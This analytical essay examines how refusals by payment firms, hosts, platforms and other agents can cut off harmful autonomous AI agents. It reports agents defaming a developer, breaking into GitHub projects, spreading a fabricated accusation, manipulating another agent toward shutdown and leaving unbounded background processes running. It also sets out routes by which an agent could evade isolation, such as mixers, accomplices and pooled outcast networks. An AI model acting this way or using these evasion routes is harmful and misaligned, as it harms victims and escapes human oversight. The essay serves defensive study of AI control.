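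One person, the agent's operator, could have halted it at any time. The operator, who came forward anonymously, had been running it on a virtual machine and switching between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator let it run for six days after the attack. When the agent passed on the criticism, the operator only told it to act more professionally, according to the operator's account in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

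If the operator had stopped the agent an hour after the post, other maintainers would have had fewer requests to deal with. The agent also wouldn't have published its later apology, though the attack stayed online even after that. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, but he asked GitHub to keep its account visible as a public record of what had happened.

### Break-ins through a shared platform

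Later that month, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began searching public software projects for badly configured automated checks. StepSecurity, a company that investigated the campaign, says it ran from 21 February to 2 March. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent and asked for cryptocurrency donations. A person may have been more involved than the account's description of itself suggests.

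The attacker submitted what looked like an ordinary contribution, and the project's automated checks ran the attacker's code. InfoQ (2026) reports that this succeeded in five of the seven projects targeted, while Robert, who discovered one of the attacks separately, cites at least four confirmed cases. Maintainers could not prevent the attack by reading the contribution and rejecting it, because the checks had already run by then.

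The table's "No" for break-ins is slightly too strong. When an intruder depends on a platform it shares with its victims, the platform can isolate it for them, at least until it opens another account. The victims here were not cooperating with the attacker, so they could not stop it by withdrawing cooperation. But the attacker was reaching all of them through GitHub, which has since removed the account, shutting it out of every project on the site at once.

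Cutting an agent off achieves less when it has stolen credentials, because these can work from any account or machine. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, warned open-source projects that the campaign was also taking credentials. The worst damage was to Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner. SC Media reports that Trivy lost its older releases and that a malicious file appeared under its name on Open VSX. Removing an account from GitHub would not remove that file, because Open VSX is a separate site for code-editor extensions.

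Aqua's team took the file down and revoked the token that the attacker had used to publish it. Robert puts the period of exposure at about 34 hours. Revoking the token was also a form of refusal, but it applied to anyone who held the token. Unlike refusing to deal with a particular agent, this works against an intruder that nobody has identified.

### Three tests in the laboratory

In several experiments by Shapira and colleagues, dependent harm is unusually easy to distinguish from other harm because the researchers could see everything the agents did. They were looking for weaknesses and did not measure how often each one occurs, so the cases show what can happen but not how likely it is.

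In one test, a researcher posed as the owner of the agent Ash, told it that a man named Haman Harasha, who was made up, was threatening the owner, and asked it to spread the word as widely as possible. Ash tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but the post failed because Moltbook had suspended Ash for an unrelated reason. The suspension made almost no difference to the harm, because Ash also emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list and beyond, and recipients were asking about it within minutes.

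The case of an agent manipulating other agents matched the prediction in the table, with one complication. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution", a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could edit at any time. The researcher then added invented holidays with special instructions. One holiday called for Ash to trick other agents into shutting down, and Ash sent manipulative emails to an agent named Flux. Ash refused such instructions about half the time, but eventually complied each time the researcher reworded them.

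Flux could have ended its own part in this by ignoring Ash's emails. But Ash had also shared the link to the constitution with Jarvis, unprompted. If Jarvis had adopted the document, the researcher could have used it to keep instructing Jarvis after everyone had stopped dealing with Ash. The other agents would have needed to refuse the document as well as Ash.

The last test produced both dependent and self-contained harm from the same agent. Researchers trying to make the agents waste computing power told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, and the two kept going for about an hour. Cutting off either agent would have ended the exchange, since it needed both. In another attempt, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file that each check would alter. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, reported that the setup was complete and moved on. Those programs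 needed no replies, so they would have kept running on the owner's server until Ash or someone else stopped them there.

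## Harms that depend on payment and paying customers

Isolation is most likely to work against harm done for money. An agent that sells fake concert tickets needs a company to process the payments, and that company can block sales to every buyer at once by refusing. The strongest evidence that this works predates AI agents and comes from two studies of people who sold pills, imitation watches and pirated software through spam email around 2010.

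### Everything a spam sale needed

Most spammers advertised other people's shops for a commission, typically 30% to 50% of each sale. The commission came from affiliate programs, businesses that supplied the web pages, took the payments and arranged delivery. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed this trade from the email to the delivered parcel to find which part would be hardest to replace.

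They gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Some came from seven outside collections, and the rest from spam-sending software that the team ran under observation. Automated browsers opened the advertised sites, covering the domains behind 98% of the links, while other tools recorded who had registered each domain and whose servers it used. By grouping pages with similar content, the team tied 365 million of the links to only 45 programs. Thirty sold pharmaceuticals, ten sold replicas and five sold software.

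The researchers attempted 120 purchases to find out where customers' money went, because browsing could not show this. They used a new prepaid Visa card each time, and the card issuer's records showed the seller's bank. Of the 120 attempts, 76 were authorized, 56 went on to final payment, and 49 orders arrived.

A single sale could involve half a dozen countries. In one example, a network of hijacked computers sent an advertisement for a site called Pharmacy Express. Its domain came from a Russian registrar (a company that sells web addresses), its web server was in Brazil, its payment page was in Turkey and its bank was in Azerbaijan. The tablets arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

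Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorized purchases, and three of them served over 95% of the trade. The researchers could not see total sales, so they calculated this share by weighting each program by how much spam advertised it. They also assumed that each program used the same bank for all its sites, which their purchases largely confirmed.

### Why a bank account was harder to replace

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian registrar, NauNet, supplied almost 40% of the domains. But a seller that lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar and had about 900 registrars to choose from. Servers were nearly as easy to replace. Hosting companies that ignored complaints charged from $30 a month, and criminals sold access to hacked computers for as little as $5 per thousand.

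To get a new bank account, a seller had to find a bank willing to take a high-risk business, then satisfy the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor. Levchenko and colleagues could not find even a middleman who would provide an account in less than five days. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. A seller whose account closed could also forfeit all the money held back, often more than $1 million.

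Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months. Many programs changed banks during that time, but only one of the banks they moved to was not already on the researchers' list. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the listed banks, because issuers could update such a list faster than sellers could open accounts. The proposal had not been put into practice in 2011.

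### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Brand owners soon tried something similar, but they pressured the seller's bank instead of the buyer's. Visa had tightened its rules in June 2011 and raised its fines for banks that served sellers of counterfeits. A brand owner could now buy a fake copy of its own product and report the sale to Visa, which used the payment record to identify the seller's bank. The bank then had to act on the account or risk a fine. Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies, told Krebs on Security that this approach "doesn't require a judge" or much technical skill.

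McCoy and colleagues followed 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs over two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. They obtained the dates of about 170 complaints and found that, in all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

The table shows whether a program carried on selling through another account after one went out of use, judging by the researchers' next purchases from it.

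| | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints mostly forced pharmacies to change banks, which was expensive but did not make them more likely to stop selling. The software sellers did much worse, although the 38% figure represents only six of sixteen accounts.

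McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. The complaints against pharmacies were scattered, but one software company pursued every program and then each new account it opened. Savage (2013) identifies the company as Microsoft and reports that 90% of the programs selling software shut down. New ones closed quickly, and the remaining affiliates would not sell Microsoft products.

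Microsoft may not deserve all the credit, because a Latvian bank that several of the software sellers used collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons. Some sellers had also learned to recognize test purchases, so a failed order did not always mean that a shop could no longer take payments. But the sellers' own messages support the main finding. One program, OEMPay, told its affiliates in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Even among the pharmacies, a program called Cashadmin shut down because processing orders cost it more than it earned from them.

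The surviving sellers tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned customers to confirm orders, and a few asked for a photo ID or a prescription. These checks also put off real customers. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

Two other sellers, both software shops, removed the grounds for complaint by dropping the complaining company's products. They kept their banks and continued selling pirated copies of other companies' software. Many pharmacies disguised their sales as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics. About 10% of pharmacy payments were mislabeled in 2010, rising to close to 70% in the last two months of the study. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain.

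A few programs that had lost card payments turned to Western Union, cash on delivery, PayPal or Bitcoin. The software sellers' attempts with PayPal and Bitcoin failed.

### What carries over from human sellers to agents

Test purchases, which investigators have used against human criminals, also work well against agents. Anyone can buy something from a suspicious agent and see which account or address receives the money. If the payment is in cryptocurrency, the blockchain also shows the address's other payments. The agent can respond by using a new address for every customer or by screening its buyers. Human criminals have screened buyers too, with payment processors filtering out test purchases and sharing blacklists of suspected investigators (McCoy, 2016).

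The spam sellers depended on card payments because their customers, the Western public, paid by card. An agent that sells pills to the public depends on cards in much the same way. But an agent that sells stolen data or hacking services to other agents has customers with crypto wallets, so it may never need a card payment.

The cost of starting again is the part of the spam comparison that applies least to agents. A spam seller who lost a bank account lost weeks of business and a large deposit, but an agent can create a new wallet address for free. In this respect, a wallet is more like a spammer's domain than a spammer's bank account. Freezing a wallet can deprive the agent of whatever money is in it, but doesn't stop the agent from being paid at another address.

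An agent's motives may also differ from those of human sellers. In Savage's figures, profit was only about 16% of revenue, so a modest loss of sales could make the business not worthwhile, and many of the people running it gave up. An agent instructed to keep selling might continue at a loss for as long as it can pay its bills.

### Where each payment route can be refused

x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025, builds payment into ordinary web requests. The agent requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, usually in a stablecoin. Sellers often use an outside service, called a facilitator, to check the payment and submit it to the blockchain.

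Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from 2025, gives the seller a signed record, called a mandate, of what a person has authorized an agent to buy. The money then moves separately by card, bank transfer or stablecoin.

| Route | Who can refuse or freeze | What starting again takes |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | The buyer's bank, the card network, the seller's bank and any processor between them | A registered business, identity checks and often days or weeks |
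| Bank account | The bank, on its own decision or under a legal order | Another identity check, normally on a real person or company |
| Stablecoins such as USDT and USDC | The issuer, and any exchange that turns them into dollars | A new address, but the frozen money stays frozen |
| Bitcoin and ether | No issuer exists, but exchanges and sellers can refuse them | A new address, with the money still available |
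| x402 | The seller, the facilitator if there is one, and the stablecoin's issuer | A new address with unfrozen money in it |
| AP2 | The seller, and everyone who can refuse the underlying payment | A new mandate from a person |

Cards and bank accounts are the hardest payment methods for an agent to set up on its own and the easiest for others to cut off. An agent without an owner has a similar problem with AP2, since it has nobody to sign its mandates.

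Stablecoin issuers are the closest modern equivalent to the spammers' three banks. Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC make up most of the stablecoin market. To freeze an address, the issuer adds it to a blocklist in the token's smart contract, which then rejects every transfer from that address. The agent still has its private key but can no longer use it to move the tokens. Some stablecoins, such as DAI, have no such blocklist.

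### How fast a freeze can be

A theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, tested the issuers on 29 October 2026. The tracing firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis attribute the theft to North Korean hackers, according to The Korea Times' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026). The case is therefore evidence about how fast a freeze can work, but not about how an agent would respond to one.

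The hackers moved most of the money in about 20 minutes. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026), which relies on TRM Labs for its timings, reports that Tether froze $971 million in USDT 37 minutes after the main transfers, and that Circle froze $823 million in USDC three minutes later. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that further freezes brought the total above $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm. By comparison, closing a spammer's bank account could take 30 days.

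The hackers still had about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin. No issuer can freeze either currency, but other parties occasionally can. *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-written Basis Desk news report citing the analytics firm Elliptic, says that the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, moved stolen assets without the hackers' key. For most of the rest, investigators have to wait until the money reaches an exchange, and Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told EconoTimes that further recovery depends on finding it there in time.

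A harmful agent would probably not face such a fast response. Binance is well known to both issuers, and billions of dollars were at stake. In ordinary cases, Tether describes freezing funds at the request of authorities, and it says it works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries. Someone who lost $50 to a fraudulent agent would first have to persuade one of those agencies to request a freeze.

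Small sums are also easier to move out of reach. An agent could swap $800 in USDC for ether in under a minute, but a thief with $800 million would struggle to do so in half an hour because such a large trade would worsen the exchange rate.

Faster freezes would help, but they are more likely to freeze the wrong money. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the wallets frozen after the theft did not belong to the hackers. If issuers started freezing addresses based only on other agents' accusations, an agent could put honest competitors out of business by falsely accusing them.

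### Where refusing payment falls short

Blocking a payment does the most good when the payment is the harm. If a buyer's bank refuses to pay a fake ticket seller, the buyer loses nothing. In theft or extortion, the money is the reward for harm that has already happened. Freezing it may let the victim recover something and may discourage people from trying again, but it would not necessarily discourage an agent that somebody has instructed to keep breaking in.

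Some harms bring in no money. MJ Rathbun earned nothing from its post about Scott Shambaugh, so no bank or stablecoin issuer could have prevented the post by refusing a payment. Nothing suggests that hackerbot-claw's break-ins depended on the donations it asked for. Payment firms could still stop such an agent from paying for its servers, which may eventually shut it down if it has no other money.

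An agent can also keep its money in assets that nobody can freeze. It might sell only for bitcoin, or swap each stablecoin payment for ether as soon as it arrives. To keep exchanges from recognizing the coins, it can pass them through a mixer such as Tornado Cash, which hides where they came from. Selling only for bitcoin loses customers, because many people will not or cannot pay in it. The agent also has to find server and model providers that accept the assets it holds.

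The remaining way around a refusal is to use a human accomplice. McCoy and colleagues describe middlemen who registered shell companies, opened bank accounts for them and sold access to spam sellers whom no bank would knowingly accept. North Korean hackers similarly used underground brokers in China to turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash, according to TRM Labs findings reported in Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*.

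An accomplice could do the same for an agent by passing the identity checks, taking card payments in the name of an ordinary business and forwarding the proceeds to it in cryptocurrency. The bank would see only the business, and the accomplice might not know that the client is an agent.

This help costs money. In 2012, a middleman serving high-risk sellers could charge 10% or more of revenue for card processing, while an ordinary shop might pay less than 2%. Using an accomplice also gives investigators a person to look for. That person has a name, a bank account and something to lose, so a court can act against them even if nobody can find the machine the agent runs on.

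## How many parties must refuse before an agent is cut off

Three banks handled almost all the spam trade, so a few refusals could seriously damage it. An agent that needs a server has far more suppliers to choose from, so many more of them would have to refuse before it was cut off.

### Where one willing supplier is enough

Suppose 95% of the companies that rent out servers refuse a particular agent, and the agent asks them one after another. The chance that the first 60 all refuse is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, which is about 5%, so the agent finds a server about 95% of the time. In general, if a share *c* of suppliers refuse and the agent tries *n* of them, its chance of finding a willing one is:

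*1 − cⁿ*

To get that chance below 5%, about 99.9% of suppliers would have to refuse.

The formula assumes suppliers decide independently, but often they don't. If all 60 companies check the same blocklist, they will all refuse an agent on the list, while an agent missing from it could rent from any of them. A shared list is probably the only practical way to reach 99.9%, but listing an honest agent by mistake would shut it out everywhere.

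The formula also assumes that the agent searches at random. Even when 99% of the market refuses, an agent could find a willing host on the first try if hosts that ignore complaints, like those the spam sellers used, advertise for customers.

### Where refusal only causes a delay

An agent can move money on Ethereum only if a block producer includes its transaction in a block. Producers take turns, and a new block normally appears every 12 seconds. If 90% of producers leave the transaction out, each block has a 10% chance of coming from one of the others. The transaction then waits ten blocks on average, or about two minutes.

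*Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) uses "censorship" to mean extra delay rather than permanent exclusion. If control over blocks passes quickly between independent parties, no single party can hold a transaction up for long.

Leaving an agent's transaction out of new blocks works only if practically every block producer does it. A majority is enough if producers also reject other people's blocks that contain the transaction. On Ethereum, for example, validators take turns proposing blocks and vote on which blocks join the chain. If validators with most of the voting weight rejected any block containing the agent's transaction, that block would drop out of the chain and its producer would lose the reward.

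Rejecting valid blocks is also much more drastic, because the network could split in two if the minority carried on with its own version. Some researchers want to make it harder to exclude transactions from Ethereum. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* proposes a system that would invalidate blocks whose producers persistently leave transactions out.

### Where partial refusal already helps

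An agent that spreads a false rumour needs an audience, which shrinks with each platform that refuses to carry the rumour. The table compares this with the other two cases. It assumes that suppliers decide independently, that nobody rejects other people's blocks, and that all platforms are the same size.

| Coverage | Chance of finding a willing host in 60 tries | Average wait on Ethereum | Audience left |
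|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 24 seconds | 50% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 2 minutes | 10% |
| 95% | 95% | 4 minutes | 5% |
| 99% | 45% | 20 minutes | 1% |
| 99.9% | 6% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 0.1% |

At 90% coverage, the rumour no longer reaches most of its audience, but the agent can still easily get a server and make payments.

Some services get worse for the remaining users when others leave. A cryptocurrency mixer hides each user among all the others. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, a withdrawal could belong to any of them. If 900 of them withdraw, the remaining 100 are ten times easier to pick out, even though nobody has refused to serve them.

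### Sanctions on software that nobody could halt

The mixer Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum and several other blockchains. A user deposits a fixed amount and keeps a secret code. Later, the user sends the contract a cryptographic proof that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the contract pays the money to a new address.

In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers gave up the power to change its contracts. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions that prohibited Americans from dealing with the mixer, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. According to TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover*, users had deposited about that much in total, so the Treasury's figure probably includes a lot of legitimate money.

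The contracts kept running throughout the sanctions. An American appeals court ruled in November 2024 that they were not property the Treasury could sanction, describing them as "unownable, uncontrollable, and unchangeable" (quoted by the law firm Troutman, 2025). The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. The case is a natural experiment in isolation because, for 957 days, other parties could refuse to deal with the software but could not stop it.

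Tornado Cash's main websites went offline, some exchanges blocked transactions involving its addresses, and major wallets disabled access or displayed warnings. But anyone with some technical skill could still send a transaction directly to the contracts.

### How far use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity on Ethereum before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. Deposits fell from an average of 1,184 a week to 307. The announcement seems to have come as a surprise, since the price of Tornado Cash's token reached a local peak the day before. Users are therefore less likely to have changed their behaviour in advance.

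*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) added two more blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, and extended the period studied to June 2025. Activity on all three blockchains fell by more than 90% within a month. BNB Smart Chain and Polygon have weaker ties to the United States, but the same wallets serve all three and apply the same checks. Refusals that look like separate decisions may therefore come from one piece of shared software.

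Other estimates range more widely. Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, an analysis from Cambridge Judge Business School, report that daily transactions fell by 97% on the original Tornado Cash and 91% on another version, Tornado Nova. Liu, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions*, found that the value of deposits fell by 71% over the whole sanctions period. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) gave an early estimate of 83%.

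| Source | What it compares | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Brownworth and colleagues | Average weekly transactions on Ethereum, up to December 2023 | 72% |
| Liu and colleagues | Value deposited on Ethereum, 966 days before and 957 days after | 71% |
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* | Daily deposits, up to 1 October 2022 | 83% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains, within a month | Over 90% |
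| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions on the original Tornado Cash | 97% |
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions on all Ethereum privacy tools, whole periods | 48% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Cristodaro and colleagues reported more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions, over three times the New York Fed study's 1,184. Liu and colleagues counted 150,403 deposits in 966 days, or about 1,090 a week, so 3,800 looks more like a peak than an average. If deposits then settle at about 307 a week, the fall is 92% from 3,800 but 74% from 1,184.

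The 48% figure is lower because it includes other privacy tools, which some users switched to. One of them, Railgun, grew from 13% of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. Since 2023 it has checked deposits against lists of addresses linked to thefts and sanctions.

The sanctions may not explain all of the decline. Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had no similar mixer, unaffected by the sanctions, for comparison. TRM Labs estimates that the money entering all mixers each quarter fell from over $3 billion in 2021 to about $1 billion for much of 2023 and 2024. But Tornado Cash shrank faster than the rest, and its share of all mixing fell from nearly 59% in the second quarter of 2022 to about 16% by the end of the year.

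### How much of the money came back

After a rush of withdrawals in August 2022, deposits gradually overtook withdrawals again. Brownworth and colleagues found that the pools for deposits of 0.1, 1 and 10 ether held more on average after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool, which contains most of the money, held less. This comparison overstates the recovery, because the earlier average goes back to 2020, when the pools were still filling up.

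Tornado Cash held about 221,000 ether when the sanctions began and 144,000 when they ended, a fall of about a third, based on balances reported by Liu and colleagues. The decline had apparently stopped by June 2025, when the Ethereum pools held about 148,000 ether, based on Cristodaro and colleagues' counts of deposits and withdrawals. This conflicts with their description of the pools as still draining after the sanctions ended.

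They also found no rebound in activity after the Treasury lifted the sanctions, though they had only three months of data. TRM Labs, which measured money over a longer period, found that Tornado Cash's share of mixing had recovered to over 40% by late 2025. That share dropped to just over 20% in 2026, but the mixer had taken in more than $700 million that year by June.

### Who left and who stayed

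Wu and Bear conclude that lawful users left Tornado Cash after the sanctions, while criminals adapted. They cite an estimate that about 70% of the money passing through it before the sanctions had no link to crime. The share of depositors whose money came from exchanges, which generally check their customers' identities, fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards. The share whose money came from addresses with no known owner rose from 76% to 95%.

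This is suggestive but not conclusive. Some exchanges had started blocking transactions with Tornado Cash, so an honest customer who still wanted to use it might have moved the money through a private address first. Wu and Bear's method would then count that customer among the unknowns. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* reports that only 75 of the 487 addresses that deposited in the first weeks of the sanctions had deposited before, but people who want privacy often use a new address anyway.

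The evidence that thieves kept using Tornado Cash is better. Liu and colleagues examined 60 cases from the sanctions period in which attackers stole more than $100,000 on Ethereum and then laundered it. Tornado Cash was the main tool in 47 of them. There is no matching figure from before the sanctions, so the number of thieves using it may still have fallen. On 8 August 2024, two years after the sanctions began, the attacker behind the theft from Nomad, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, made 99.5% of the day's deposits by value. TRM Labs, which sells tracing services, says it traced the Nomad theft to a standard fit for court.

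An agent that sells to the general public could lose most of its customers in the same way, because they can shop elsewhere and have something to lose by ignoring a warning. An agent that launders money for thieves would probably keep more of its customers.

Tornado Cash is an imperfect stand-in for an agent, however. An agent could open a new website, look for different customers or change its name, which Tornado Cash could not do, so refusals might affect an agent less. On the other hand, the Tornado Cash contracts had no bills to pay, so losing three-quarters of their users could not shut them down.

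### One company that kept saying yes

The sanctions also tested the calculation of delay. On Ethereum, specialized firms called builders usually assemble the blocks, and the validator whose turn it is, called the proposer, picks one. Brownworth and colleagues call a block "non-cooperative" if it contains a Tornado Cash transaction. By their fitted trend, the share of such blocks rose from about 0.7% in September 2022 to about 1.4% in December 2023.

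A willing builder can include a Tornado Cash transaction only if somebody has sent one, and few people were sending them, so the figure does not mean that 99% of producers refused. The rise may reflect growing use of the mixer more than growing defiance.

A lower court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, and by the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Among large builders, Titan Builder, which made about 11% of all blocks, produced nearly all the blocks that still included them. If every other builder had refused, a transaction would have waited about nine blocks on average, or just under two minutes.

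Brownworth and colleagues regard this dependence on a single builder as a weakness in Ethereum's resistance to censorship. If Titan had also stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, users would have had to rely on much smaller builders and could have waited hours. But anyone can become a builder, and a proposer can assemble a block itself, so someone else might have included the transactions.

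The parties who kept processing Tornado Cash transactions wouldn't have done it for the fees, because blocks with those transactions earned 15% to 23% less in the priority fees that users pay for faster service. Brownworth and colleagues infer that these parties acted on principle, but indifference would fit the evidence equally well.

The two largest proposers, which together proposed 40% of blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout. The network's nodes, the computers that keep copies of the blockchain, did not reject these blocks. Rejecting them could have excluded the transactions instead of only delaying them.

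Even the strictest refusals covered only direct transactions with the mixer, Tornado Cash. The builder rsync-builder produced 734,343 blocks during the sanctions without including any such transactions. But Liu and colleagues found that it handled transactions from people holding money withdrawn from the mixer about as often as other builders did.

Refusing everyone who has touched the money is a poor solution. In the two days after the sanctions on Tornado Cash began, pranksters or protesters withdrew 12 ether from the mixer in tiny amounts and sent it to well-known addresses. Those addresses controlled at least 9 million ether, and some services that screened for any contact with the mixer then blocked innocent people.

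### When social media servers block one another

The US government opposed Tornado Cash. Administrators in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts, have no such authority behind them. If people on another server are abusive, an administrator cannot remove their accounts and can only filter that server's posts, try to persuade its owner to act, or cut the server off completely, which is known as defederation. Their position is much closer to that of people facing a harmful agent in an open network.

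*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) studied 214 such blocks from 2021 and 2022. It followed 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on the servers that blocked them. Each of the 258 had previously replied to someone on the server that later blocked theirs.

The researchers matched each account with a similar one that no block had affected, based on how much it posted, how often it replied to people on other servers and how large its own server was. They then compared how the two changed over the 13 weeks before and after the block. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups, such as a general drop in posting over the summer. It does not remove differences that the matching missed, and these may exist because administrators do not choose which servers to block at random.

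A typical account on a blocked server went from 24.9 posts a week just before the block to 19.6 just after, a fall of about 21%, while its matched account posted 22.8. Accounts on the blocking servers showed no measurable drop compared with their matches, so blocking another server seems to do little harm to the server that blocks.

The researchers also used software to score how rude or disrespectful each post was, and found no detectable change on either side. Blocking protected the people on the blocking server and made the people it shut out slightly less active, but not more polite to those who could still read their posts.

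The 21% figure applies only to limited isolation. Colglazier and colleagues excluded accounts whose servers were involved in blocks on several different days, so they did not measure what happens when most of the network refuses the same server. They also could not see private messages or tell whether people had moved to other servers. An agent may not respond like these users. People tend to post less when they lose readers, but an agent instructed to post 25 times a week could keep doing so without any readers.

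### Gab and networks of the excluded

Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, was isolated much more severely. In October 2018, a man who had posted there killed eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Gab's web host, domain registrar and payment processors all dropped it. It was offline for about a week, until another registrar accepted it.

In July 2019, Gab switched to a modified version of Mastodon, the most popular Fediverse software, which could have connected it to the rest of the Fediverse. Most servers blocked it. Gab kept running because it had its own servers, and its users mainly wanted to talk to one another. The blocks kept Gab's posts away from people on other servers but could not stop its members from encouraging each other or harming people offline.

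Isolated agents might similarly form their own network. Colglazier and colleagues cite research on two toxic communities that regrouped on other sites after Reddit banned them. Both became less active, but one also became more extreme. Wu and Bear describe criminals who moved from Tornado Cash to other mixers and then, after authorities sanctioned or seized those, to services that exchange tokens or move them between blockchains.

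Agents could probably regroup faster than people. The agents in OpenAI's tests needed less than two days to replace the message board that the company had wiped. Agents can also share resources, so one that has its own copy of a model and a machine powerful enough to run it can answer requests from agents that every model provider has refused.

This makes coverage harder. If refusals leave each agent with only a 10% chance of keeping a supplier, and those chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one agent in a group of 20 keeps one. That agent can then buy for the other 19. A list that is good enough to isolate a single agent may therefore fail against a group.

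Such a network would have problems too. Its members would have good reason to distrust one another, since many would be there because they had cheated somebody. Investigators could send in their own agents posing as outcasts. And no group of agents can yet make its own chips or generate its own electricity, so at least one member would have to keep buying them from outside.

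## How isolation can starve an agent until it stops

Even a network of outcast agents has to buy machines and electricity from someone, and most agents have to keep buying much more than that. If isolation leaves an agent unable to pay, it eventually halts, even if nobody finds its machine. The time this takes is the agent's runway, which is how long it can cover its costs with the funds it already has. A supplier can halt an agent much sooner by refusing to sell it something it needs at every step, such as a hosted model.

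### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that can pay for, copy and adapt itself without ongoing human help. They expect such agents to develop through four levels, each adding an ability. The table gives the weak point at each level. The level 4 entry is an inference from problems Qu and colleagues describe elsewhere in their paper.

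| Level | What the agent can do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing from a sponsor | The sponsor can stop the process or revoke the credentials |
| 2. Self-funded | Earn at least as much as it spends, and pay its own bills | It depends on one host or account, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines, copy its keys and memory to them, and carry on there | Others may remove copies faster than it makes them |
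| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | It still needs money and machines, and a bad change could break it |

Qu and colleagues expect a level 4 agent to respond to countermeasures by changing tactics. New tactics can help the agent find another machine or another source of income, but it still needs both. Reliable self-modification is also an unsolved problem, because an agent that tries to improve itself may break something that used to work. Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

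Starvation matters mainly at level 2 and above. At level 1, a sponsor with a salary can pay to keep an agent running for years after its last customer has left, although a court can pursue the sponsor.

### Income, costs and runway

An agent reaches level 2 when it breaks even, which Qu and colleagues write as:

*E[R] ≥ C*

Here *E[R]* is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and *C* is what it costs to run over the same period. The cost includes model use, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries.

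An isolated agent loses revenue when customers refuse to deal with it. Its costs can also rise if most hosts refuse it, because the remaining hosts can charge more. Each refusal wastes money too, since the agent pays for the model to write the request and then pays again for it to work out what to do instead.

Once an agent's costs exceed its revenue, the number of days it can keep running is its savings divided by its daily loss. Suppose an agent has $2,000, earns $60 a day and spends $50. If isolation cuts its earnings to $10 a day and raises its costs to $60, it loses $50 a day and runs out of money in 40 days.

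A weaker quarantine takes much longer to stop the agent. If isolation only cuts earnings to $45 a day and leaves costs at $50, the agent loses $5 a day and can keep going for 400 days. Large savings also prolong its survival, so an agent with a million dollars would last about 55 years even at a loss of $50 a day.

Freezing the agent's money avoids this problem. If the agent holds its $2,000 in a stablecoin and the issuer freezes the funds on the first day, the agent can't pay its next bill and stops when that bill is due. That could be within seconds if it pays for each request to its model, though a server it has paid for in advance may stay on until the end of the month.

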